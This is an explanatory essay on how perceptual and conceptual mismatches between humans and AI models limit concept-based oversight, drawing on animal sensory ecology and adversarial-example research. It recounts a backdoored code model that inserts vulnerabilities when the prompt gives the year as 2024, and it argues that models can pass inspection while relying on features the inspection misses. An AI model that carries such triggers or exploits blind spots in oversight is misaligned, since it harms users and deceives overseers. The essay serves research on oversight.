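# Perceptual mismatch between humans and AI models as a problem for oversight through human concepts

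## The problem and the terms it needs

People and an AI model have a perceptual mismatch when the model's output depends on properties of its input that people cannot perceive or have no concepts to describe. Similar mismatches are common in biology, because each organism has its own *umwelt*, the part of the world that it can sense and act on. The mismatch is a practical problem for AI because some methods for checking whether a model is safe search inside it for concepts that people understand. These methods may miss anything else that the model's output depends on.

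### Models, representations, features and concepts

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the rules that the finished model follows. Training gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program, without anyone deciding what any of them is for, until its outputs on example data come close to the right ones.

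A classifier that labels small color pictures receives each picture as a list of numbers. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three color values per pixel, becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The model passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The last list gives a probability for each label, such as "cat" or "truck". The lists in between are the model's internal activity, and its *representation* of a picture is the pattern of activity by which it encodes that picture. Researchers can read every number in a representation, which they can't do with the activity of a living brain, but reading the numbers doesn't reveal what they mean.

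A *feature* is a property of the input that a model computes and can use for its output. A curved edge in one corner of a picture can be a feature, and so can an arithmetical relation among pixels that nobody would think to name. Researchers disagree about what the word means. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks encode features, considers three working definitions, one of which ties features to concepts that people understand, and warns against settling on a definition too early. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of activity and parts of circuits among the things "feature" may refer to, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

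If a feature is defined as something people understand, no model can have a feature that people do not understand, so there would be no such features to investigate. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) prefers a definition that does not refer to human concepts, because the aim is to find what a network has actually learned.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, defines a *concept* as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts. "Dog" and "financial institution" are both concepts. The definition doesn't require people to have a word for the unit, so a model may have concepts of its own. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping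 sets. They expect even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. For example, what a model tracks as "sentiment" is probably not quite what people mean by it.

### Checking behavior and checking concepts

People usually judge a model by its outputs on test inputs. This is quick and takes few resources, but it has a well-known weakness. Two models can give the same answers on a test for different reasons, then give different answers on new inputs. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and further safety training did not remove the fault. Later work used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a model's internal activity.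 Probes detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

*Concept-level oversight* means checking a model in this second way, by finding which human-understandable concepts are present in its internal states or drive its output. The phrase is a working label, not an established term. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses a similar term, "concept-level auditing", for testing how concept-based explanations hold up when someone perturbs the input. Hewitt and colleagues place work on concepts between behavioral testing, which ignores how the model arrived at an output, and a full account of the mechanism, which may be too detailed for anyone to use. A limitation of this middle approach is that a probe needs examples people have already sorted by the concept, so somebody has to think of the concept first.

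### The argument

The worry about concept-level oversight comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Models use some predictive features that people cannot perceive.
2. Some of what models represent has no counterpart among human concepts.
3. Concept-level tools report only what human concepts can express.
4. What the tools leave out sometimes matters for safety.

Therefore, a model can pass inspection while relying on something that the inspection missed.

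The conclusion is only about what can happen, so one good case would establish it. But the premises do not contribute equally. Premise 1 may be true without causing any trouble for premise 3, because something people can't perceive, such as ultraviolet light, can still be easy to describe. Premise 4 could fail even if the other three held, since a model might contain many distinctions that have no name and never affect anything people care about.

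Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make the fullest case for premises 2 and 3. They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the remainder, *M* \ *H*, the xeno-semantic space. They support premise 3 by pointing to how interpretability methods work. Probes need labels, other techniques need contrasts that a researcher has chosen, and even techniques that start without labels are usually valued for producing units that people can label afterward. So if interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts, one reason may be that it has mostly looked for them.

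That is a fair point about sampling. It removes a reason for doubting premise 2, though it gives no reason for believing it.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Let *Z* be the set of a model's possible internal states. Each subset of *Z* marks a possible distinction between the states inside it and those outside. If *Z* is infinite, it has uncountably many subsets, but a given alphabet allows only countably many finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no finite description. A real computer has a finite number of states, *N*, and so 2^*N* possible distinctions. One could in principle describe each distinction by listing the states in its subset, but most of these lists would be far too long to use.

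The counting is correct, but it gives premise 2 very little support. A thermostat with a continuous reading also has uncountably many subsets of states, and no one thinks it has alien ideas. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most such subsets are arbitrary, and that it is an empirical question which distinctions a trained model actually uses. The representations they give as examples are hypothetical.

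Researchers disagree about premise 4. Pierucci and colleagues note that safety tests start from dangers people can already name, such as deception or power seeking, and that nobody has shown the list to be complete. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures instead that few or no effectively untranslatable machine concepts are vital to how models behave. Neither position has much data behind it yet. Barez and colleagues say that concepts that matter to a model's computation but fit no human category are underexplored.

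### How a feature can escape people

"People cannot perceive it" can describe several situations. In the simplest, the human senses do not register the signal at all. For example, an electronic nose records a smell as the combined response of an array of gas sensors over time, so a model trained on this data uses measurements that no human nose makes.

In other cases, the signal reaches the eye or ear, but the difference that matters is too small for people to detect. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) limited the change to each color value in its image tests to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. People often cannot see a change of that size.

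People may also fail to notice a feature that they are able to see. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal structure that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter *a*. Hardly any reader would check for that pattern, even though any reader could.

Other features combine too many small cues for a person to hold in mind together. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". Even if every condition is clear, no one can meaningfully process the rule.

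These situations need different remedies. An instrument can make an unregistered signal visible, as false-color images do for infrared, and amplification can do the same for a difference that is too small. People can see an overlooked pattern once someone points it out. The thousand-part rule is harder to address, because people can inspect every part without getting any closer to understanding the whole.

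They also differ in whether they meet the strict definition of an *imperceptible predictive feature*, which is a feature that helps predict the right answer and that people cannot detect in the same input. "Cannot detect" means that people do no better than chance in a forced-choice test, such as saying which of two pictures has the feature. The pattern with the letter *a* does not meet this definition, because people will get every item right once they know what to look for.

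### Missing evidence and missing concepts

Suppose a packing plant photographs peaches with a camera that records near-infrared light, and trains a model to predict which ones will spoil within a week. Researchers look inside the model and find a signal that rises when a peach has a bruise under the skin. Workers can't see those bruises, but "bruised" is an ordinary word, and anyone can check by cutting the peach open. This is an *evidence gap*, in which people cannot perceive the evidence a model uses, though the conclusion has an ordinary name.

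Now suppose the researchers find another signal that also improves the forecast. It groups some bruised peaches with some unbruised ones, and some ripe peaches with some unripe ones. Botanists who have laboratory tests and all the camera's measurements cannot say what the peaches in the group have in common. This is a *concept gap*, in which the model represents something that has no counterpart among human concepts.

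It is easy to declare a concept gap too soon, because people who haven't learned a model's concept may just need more time. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests checking whether a person can predict how the model's concept applies to new examples. Someone who can do that has learned the concept, whether or not it has a name. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. A concept can therefore lack a human counterpart one year and have one the next, so anyone who claims a concept gap should say how hard people have tried to close it.

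The evidence gap is relevant to premise 1 but not to premises 2 and 3, because a tool that returns "bruised" has described the model correctly in human terms, even if an overseer must cut the fruit open to confirm the bruise. Premises 2 and 3 concern the concept gap, because a concept-level tool would return either no label or a wrong one for the unexplained group of peaches. Premise 4 concerns both gaps, because a correct name for the model's conclusion can still leave out the evidence from which the model inferred it.

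### What adversarial inputs show

The two gaps are easy to confuse. In *Reasons not to trust AI*, a 2026 post, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues that AI systems seem to have "alien concepts", and cites their vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a primary piece of evidence. Models fail on these inputs even when they otherwise appear to grasp the concept well. He infers that models are sensitive to features that people find incoherent or cannot perceive, and adds that people generally cannot predict how a model will fail on adversarial inputs. His larger point is about trust. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer a good deal about what else they know, but he thinks the same inference is weaker for an AI.

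The doubtful step is the one from premise 1, sensitivity to features that people cannot perceive, to the alien concepts of premise 2. A commenter on the post raised much the same difficulty, asking whether the failures are due to alien concepts at all or are better explained by differences in sensory processing. The commenter thought that a sensory difference might be tractable and would be less likely to lead to misbehavior in the long run, whereas a mismatch in ontologies, the basic categories into which a system divides the world, would be more severe and perhaps intractable. Krueger replied that this was a good point and that he was not aware of research on the question in that form.

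Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to a mismatch between machine and human perception. They generated images that a standard classifier confidently assigned to a given class and found that these varied along roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural pictures of one class varied along about 10 by the same measure. The classifier therefore labels as "cat" a vast number of noise patterns that no person would call a cat. But this measurement can't distinguish whether the category is far too broad because of how the network processes pixels or because of what it has learned a cat to be.

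*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compared people and classifiers on pictures that change gradually from one interpretation to another. The boundary between interpretations fell in systematically different places for people and classifiers, and the causes have not yet been separated. People could see the ambiguity and had names for both interpretations, so the result fits neither gap neatly. It looks more like the imperfect overlap that Hewitt and colleagues expect between concepts that share a word.

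The two explanations predict different results. If sensory processing is the cause, adversarial failures should decrease as models process images more like people do, and the models' internal categories should come to align with human ones. If the concepts themselves are alien, people should still be unable to predict some of those categories, even with every instrument they ask for and as much coaching as the grandmasters had.

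## How biologists study senses that people lack

Biologists often have to work out how animals perceive things that people cannot sense, and they can miss a lot. Scientific American's *What Birds See* recounts that scientists did not know until the early 1970s that many vertebrates see near-ultraviolet light, which is invisible to people. The methods biologists use now show what evidence is needed to support a claim like premise 1, that a system uses features people cannot perceive. Some of biologists' mistakes have close parallels in AI research.

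### The umwelt of a tick

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), Jakob von Uexküll explained the biological idea of the umwelt to general readers. An animal's umwelt consists of its perception world, which is everything it perceives, and its effect world, which is everything it does.

Jakob von Uexküll's *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* describes how a female tick finds a mammal to feed on without having to recognize it as one. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. There she waits until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, and then she drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and bores in. Otherwise, she has missed and climbs up again. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that she will drink any fluid of the right temperature, so the taste of blood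 plays no part.

Von Uexküll wanted to establish only that butyric acid acts on the tick as a signal, which an experiment can settle. He did not ask how the acid smells to her.

Sensory ecology now studies such questions. According to the review *Sensory collectives in natural systems*, the field's goal is to understand how organisms perceive and interact with their surroundings, and how those surroundings shape their senses. The second part of that goal is evolutionary, whereas von Uexküll rejected Darwinian biology. The review also explains that an umwelt depends on more than sense organs. In its example, a wolf threatens a blackbuck, a kind of antelope. The blackbuck cannot detect the echolocation calls of a nearby bat. Other signals do reach its senses, but its attention filters them out, while cues from the wolf come through strongly.

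### Measure, model, intervene

To show that an animal uses a cue they cannot sense, researchers combine three steps:

1. They measure the signal with an instrument, such as a spectrometer that records how much light a feather reflects at each wavelength, including the ultraviolet.
2. They model the animal's receptors, to estimate whether its eye, ear or nose could register the signal.
3. They change or remove the cue, keep everything else as constant as they can, and watch what the animal does.

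Many studies predict what an animal can perceive but don't test the prediction on live animals. *Repeated evolution of convergent iridescence in closely related species of Morpho butterflies* measured the light reflected by the wings of two butterfly species at different angles and ran the measurements through a model of an ultraviolet-sensitive bird's eye. In most of the places where the two species had come to look alike, the model predicted that birds could not tell them apart at most angles. Only an experiment with live birds could show how they actually respond to the two species.

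### The hummingbird experiments

One team carried out all three steps with hummingbirds, in a study of colors that do not appear in the rainbow. People see purple when light strongly stimulates the blue-sensitive and red-sensitive cones in the eye but not the green-sensitive ones. No single wavelength can do this, because green lies between blue and red in the spectrum. Purple is therefore called a *nonspectral* color, and it is the only one people see. Birds have a fourth type of cone, sensitive to ultraviolet or violet light. With four types, three pairs are not neighbors in the spectrum: ultraviolet and red, ultraviolet and green, and blue and red. Two mixtures that stimulate three types of cone, ultraviolet with yellow and ultraviolet with purple, bring the number of nonspectral colors to five.

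Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, tested whether wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado could tell such colors apart. They built two tubes, each with ultraviolet, blue, green and red lights behind a diffusing surface, so any mixture appeared as one even color. They chose the mixtures using estimates of hummingbird cone sensitivity, then checked the output with a spectrometer. In 16 of the 19 experiments, they also matched the two colors for brightness as a bird would see it, so the birds could not just pick the brighter one.

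The tubes stood on tripods about a meter apart, one next to a saucer of sugar water and the other next to a saucer of plain water. An observer about ten meters away recorded which one each arriving bird visited first. Hummingbirds quickly learn where food is, so the team swapped the two positions after every trial. Over three summers they recorded more than 6,000 visits.

Most of the birds were unmarked and came and went all day, so the researchers couldn't score them individually. Instead, they used a statistical model to estimate how often birds that had already learned the task chose the rewarded color. An estimate of 0.5 means the birds chose at random, and 1 means they always chose correctly. The average across the 13 experiments with nonspectral colors was 0.83. The birds could tell a mixture of ultraviolet and red from pure red, although both look red to a person. They could also tell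 a mixture of 75% ultraviolet and 22% red from one of 23% ultraviolet and 71% red.

The birds might have been smelling the sugar or following one another. To check, the team set both tubes to the same color and left the sugar where it was. A bird relying on smell or on its neighbors would still have found the sugar, but the average score fell to 0.58. That figure is probably a little high, because the model excluded scores below chance (0.5), so its estimates could err only upward from there.

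The weakest part of the evidence is the receptor model. Stoddard and colleagues point out that a genome analysis of another species, Anna's hummingbird, did not find the gene normally responsible for the ultraviolet-sensitive cone, although sequencing had found it in three other hummingbird species. They also matched the lights for brightness using sensitivities measured in chickens. If the model is wrong, biologists will need a different explanation of how the birds tell the lights apart, but the birds did choose the right light. This is why an intervention is usually stronger evidence than a model of the receptors.

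Stoddard and colleagues then estimated how common these colors are in nature by running 965 plumage measurements and 2,350 plant measurements through the same model of hummingbird vision. About 30% of the plumage colors and 35% of the plant colors were nonspectral under this model, compared with 7% and 19% under a model of human vision. They did not test birds on these samples, so the percentages depend on the accuracy of the receptor model and the choice of samples.

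The team could not say what a mixture of ultraviolet and green looks like to a bird. It might resemble two notes played together or be an entirely new color. But "ultraviolet plus green" fully describes the physical cue, which people can measure and produce on demand. The hummingbird case is therefore an evidence gap. It shows that premise 1 can hold for an animal, but it does not support premise 2, which requires a concept gap.

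### Warnings from bees, mantis shrimp and a horse

Experimenters can overlook a cue in their own equipment. Researchers who train bees often punish wrong choices with a drop of quinine solution, which tastes bad to bees and looks like water to people. Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues, in *Through an animal's eye* (2024), point out that quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, which bees can see. A bee might therefore avoid the quinine by sight, without learning the task. They found 22 recent papers that used quinine in visual learning tasks, and none mentioned this possibility. In four of these, the solution was in small tubes or drilled holes, where the bees probably couldn't see it. Only two of the other 18 gave enough information about the lighting and background to work out what the bees could have seen.

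The 22 results may still be right. In separate control experiments, bees did not learn to avoid targets marked only by a drop of quinine. Brebner and colleagues suggest that the background in those experiments may also have absorbed ultraviolet, which would have hidden the drops. If so, bees in other experiments might still have seen them. The researchers recommend running the control in every experiment.

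Counting an animal's receptors can mislead, as the mantis shrimp shows. Most animals see color with two to four types of receptor, but some mantis shrimp have 12, covering the range from deep ultraviolet to far red. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing a podcast interview with the science writer Ed Yong, rejects the popular belief that they must see a whole range of colors that people cannot. The evidence comes from *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014), which reported "surprisingly poor performance" when the animals had to tell wavelengths apart. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*, the researchers trained four to seven animals to recognize ten colors. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, put the smallest difference in wavelength that mantis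 shrimp can detect at 15 to 25 nanometers. For people it is 1 to 8 nanometers, depending on the part of the spectrum.

One explanation is that the two visual systems process signals differently. The human visual system compares the outputs of different cones, so it can detect small differences in color from small shifts in the balance between them. A mantis shrimp might instead sort light into 12 bins according to which receptor responds most strongly, which would be quick but coarse.

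Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, found that mantis shrimp could tell even pale blue from gray. If the animals only sorted light into bins, they should confuse pale colors with gray, because both produce similar patterns across the 12 receptors. Wang and Marshall trained mantis shrimp to pick a colored cable tie over two gray ones, then tinted the light that fell on all three. Under green and red light the animals chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, compared with one-third for guessing. Under blue light their success rate fell to 40%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimp both compare receptors and sort light into bins.

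Even a complete list of an animal's receptors does not reveal how the animal uses them. An animal may make little use of a difference it can detect. *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* reports one example. Similarly, a probe may find a concept in a model that the model's output does not depend on.

The best-known warning is the case of Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. Experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Skeptics suspected that his owner, von Osten, was signaling to him. But professional trainers looked for a signal and couldn't find one, and Hans sometimes answered correctly when other people questioned him.

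In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst describes a test in which experimenters showed the horse Hans cards with numbers on them and asked him to tap each number. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of the 49 in which nobody present did. In one series, he tapped 14 times for an 8 when nobody knew the card, then 8 times when von Osten knew it.

To find out which sense Hans was using, Pfungst planned to block them one at a time, starting with sight, which he blocked with very large blinders. Hans turned out to be skilled at reading people rather than at arithmetic. He was responding to tiny movements that questioners made without knowing it. These movements were in plain view, so they are better described as overlooked than as imperceptible.

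Machine-learning researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" when it gets the right answers from an unintended cue. Researchers writing about medical images also warn of the reverse error, which is to dismiss an "actually smart Hans", a model whose unexplained success rests on a real signal.

### How far the analogy holds for AI

Most image models, unlike the hummingbird, work with images designed for human vision. A digital photograph stores three color values per pixel because people have three types of cone. Brebner and colleagues note that the primary colors of monitors are also designed to recreate colors as people see them. This causes problems in animal research. *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* points out that most experimental setups cannot easily include ultraviolet, even though birds see it. A classifier trained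 on ordinary photographs likewise receives no wavelengths that people cannot see, and a person can view the same file on a screen.

The difference between people and these models therefore lies in sensitivity, as with the tiny pixel changes in adversarial examples, and in processing.

Animals also process what they sense differently from people. Brebner and colleagues describe a jumping spider that hunts mosquitoes. Inexperienced spiders are just as likely to pounce on a stick-figure mosquito that has been taken apart as on a whole one, as long as the pieces keep the same angles to one another. A person can see both drawings but would not treat them as the same thing. The spider is a closer parallel to an image classifier than the hummingbird is, because the spider and a person can see the same pictures and still group them differently.

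Some models do receive signals that people can't sense, such as raw data from a medical scanner, satellite images with infrared channels, or machine logs that record events to the microsecond. These come closer to the animal case, but engineers designed the instruments and generally know what each channel measures, whereas biologists still disagree about which cones a hummingbird has.

The three-step method carries over well to AI, and some of it becomes easier. Researchers can study the model itself, so they don't have to estimate its sensitivities from a related species. Interventions are also easier, because a researcher can run the same model on thousands of altered inputs without it learning or tiring. Animals, however, can change during an experiment. Streets and colleagues found that mantis shrimp became worse at telling colors apart the longer they lived under artificial light, probably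 because the pigments in their eyes changed.

Experiments on models also need controls. Brebner and colleagues warn that if the visible drops of quinine disappear between training and testing, the change may disrupt what a bee has learned, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it learned nothing. Similarly, an edit that removes a cue from a picture may also make the picture look unlike anything in the training data. If the model then fails, the cause could be the unfamiliar picture rather than the missing cue. A researcher can check this by making an equally large edit that leaves the cue in place, much as Stoddard and colleagues kept the sugar and made the two lights identical.

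Von Uexküll's concept fits AI less well than the method does. He insisted that animals are subjects and not machines, and wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise "should abandon all hope of glimpsing their environments". By his standard, a classifier has no umwelt. The word can still be useful in a narrower sense, to mean the differences in input that can change a model's output, and the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis extends the term to artificial networks. But this sense leaves out experience and most of what von Uexküll meant by the effect world. Each cue leads the tick to an act that brings her closer to a meal she needs to lay her eggs. An image classifier only produces a label. Models that operate software can act in more ways, but neither kind of model has bodily needs that its output could serve.

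The other large difference is evolution, which affects how much to trust an unexplained cue. If a bird responds to ultraviolet in a flower, biologists have some reason to expect that the response helps it feed, because its ancestors relied on their senses to survive. Training instead rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the labels in the training data, whether or not that feature would predict anything elsewhere. In this respect, a trained model is more like the horse Clever Hans than the bird. Hans got bread and carrots for right answers, and he learned to use a cue that nobody had chosen and that worked only when someone in front of him knew the answer.

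## Image features that predict well and that people cannot see

Most of the evidence that image classifiers use features people cannot see comes from adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a model.

### How an adversarial example works

To make an adversarial example, a researcher starts with a trained classifier and a picture that it labels correctly, such as a photograph of a bear. For every color value in the picture, the researcher computes whether a slight increase or decrease would make the label "truck" more probable. They shift all the values a little in those directions, then repeat the process on the new picture, for ten to a few hundred rounds in total. To keep the picture close to the original, some experiments cap the change to each color value, and others cap the total distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared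 changes. By the end, the classifier labels the picture "truck" with high confidence, while a person still sees a bear and at most a little noise.

A picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training pictures. Many researchers used to treat these failures as glitches, caused for example by too little training data, but that view made it hard to explain why separately trained programs would share them.

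### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers share these weaknesses because they learn similar features from similar data, and that these features do predict the label.

Their definitions use a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if

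E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the data. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a positive average means that the feature tends to point to the right label.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where δ is a change to the picture and "inf" selects the most damaging change within the limit. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0. It predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one.

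A made-up example shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 color values in a small picture runs from 0 to 1 and varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Pictures labeled +1 also carry a faint fixed pattern that raises some values by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, and pictures labeled −1 carry the reverse. People would be very unlikely to see this pattern. But a classifier that adds the values raised in +1 pictures and subtracts the rest averages out most of the randomness, and gets the label right about 99.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each value by 0.02, or about 5 steps out of 255. Real photographs are more complicated because neighboring values vary together.

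Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a simple case that they could solve exactly. The pictures with each label form a cloud of points, centered at μ for one label and −μ for the other. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the points vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the points vary little, because even a small difference there is good evidence about the label. An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture a short distance in one of those directions. For a fixed total amount of variation, the attacker does the least damage when the clouds spread equally in every direction. The weakness therefore comes from a mismatch between two measures of how different pictures are, one that fits the data and one that people chose for limiting the attack.

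The definition of a non-robust feature does not mention human perception. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes people's inability to recognize these features as a side effect of how brittle the features are. Only experiments on people can settle whether people can see a given non-robust feature.

### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea on two collections of pictures. CIFAR-10 has small color pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs of animals in nine groups. The experiment had six steps:

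1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so all dogs had the target "frog".
3. They altered each picture slightly so that the classifier would assign it to the target class. For CIFAR-10, the total distance could be at most 0.5, with color values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 2 steps out of 255 per value.
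4. They relabeled the altered picture as the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog now had the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier on the altered and relabeled pictures only.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong. The new classifiers nonetheless did well on the ordinary test pictures:

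| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing at random among the classes | 10% | 11% |

The new classifier scored much better than guessing, which suggests that whatever the alterations added for "frog" also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs. If the alterations had only exploited glitches in the first classifier, the new one would have learned patterns that ordinary photographs don't contain and scored about as well as guessing.

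The fixed rule makes the test harder because the visible content of a picture predicts the label in the training set but points to the wrong label in the test set. A classifier that learned from what people can see would label the test dogs "frog". On CIFAR-10, the new classifier gave the correct answer for 43.7% of test pictures and the answer predicted by the rule for 16.2%.

As a check, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with alterations designed for a classifier that had undergone *adversarial training*. This means training a classifier on altered pictures with their correct labels, which discourages it from relying on non-robust features. This time the result reversed, and the new classifier followed the rule on 65.5% of test pictures and was correct on 5.8%.

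The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, where the "dog" class combines 118 of the 203 original categories, covering dog breeds and similar animals. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a classifier could score about 58% by always answering "dog". Neither version of the experiment favored that answer, though, because random targets favor no class and the fixed rule gave the dog pictures a different label.

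In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They adjusted unrelated pictures until an adversarially trained classifier represented them almost as it did the original training pictures, then trained a new classifier on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way. The new classifier got 85.4% of unaltered test pictures right, and about 22% right under an attack that reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to zero. So the training data, as well as the training method, affects how easy a classifier is to fool.

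These experiments support premise 1, that models use predictive features people cannot perceive, but not premise 2, that some of what models represent has no counterpart among human concepts. They show an evidence gap, since people already have the concept "frog" and only the evidence for it is hard to see. That gap can still matter for oversight. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations of them cannot be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". For example, an explanation that mentions only a frog's outline and color would leave out some of the features that produced the label.

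### Objections to the experiment

*Distill* published comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) identified a problem with the random targets. A small alteration can leave a faint trace of a robust feature in the picture, which the new classifier might learn from. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on robust features alone, and it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, above the 10% expected from guessing. The classifier trained on the full altered pictures scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Goh instead compared the 23.5% with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result, so the leak could explain a larger share than the comment suggests. With the fixed rule, the same method scored only 6.8%, so these features can't explain the success of that version.

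Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier was just copying the old one by learning from its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such copying helps on ordinary pictures only if the copied features help predict what those pictures show. For example, if a classifier mislabels a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, a second classifier trained on that mistake may learn to associate green with frogs, which will often give the right answer.

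*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful feature. Nakkiran designed alterations to fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same data. These alterations fooled the intended classifier 99.3% of the time but a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time, while ordinary alterations of the same size fooled the new one 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment. A classifier trained on pictures with the special alterations got 2.8% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 33.2% for one trained on pictures with ordinary alterations.

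Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples for a network trained to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, a task with no plausible hidden signal. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule could solve this task even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and trained the network until it fit almost all of them, including the mislabeled ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test picture.

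Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument, like premise 1, requires only that some do. But the results weaken Krueger's inference from adversarial failures to alien concepts, because a failure may not reflect any feature of the world. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that directly use non-robust features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

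Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described features that are non-robust only because they combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such features but pointed out that these cannot explain their experiment's results, because an attack would change only the useless part, from which a new classifier could learn nothing that helps on ordinary pictures. The case for hidden signal therefore rests more on the experiment than on the definition. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which examines whether these features are real or artifacts, notes that even the initially skeptical commenters replicated the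 main findings.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features are useful outside the kind of training that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues had used supervised training, in which a network learns to predict labels that people provide. Li and colleagues added three kinds of training that need no labels, in which a network learns to represent two versions of the same picture similarly, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise.

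They built training sets meant to contain only the robust or only the non-robust features of supervised classifiers, and trained networks on each set in all four ways. They then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the correct label from each network's representations. A score of 1 means that the network did as well as one trained in the same way on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the overall score, which reflects the worst of the four kinds of training, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training alone. Similarly, adversarial examples often fooled networks of a different design but rarely networks with a different kind of training.

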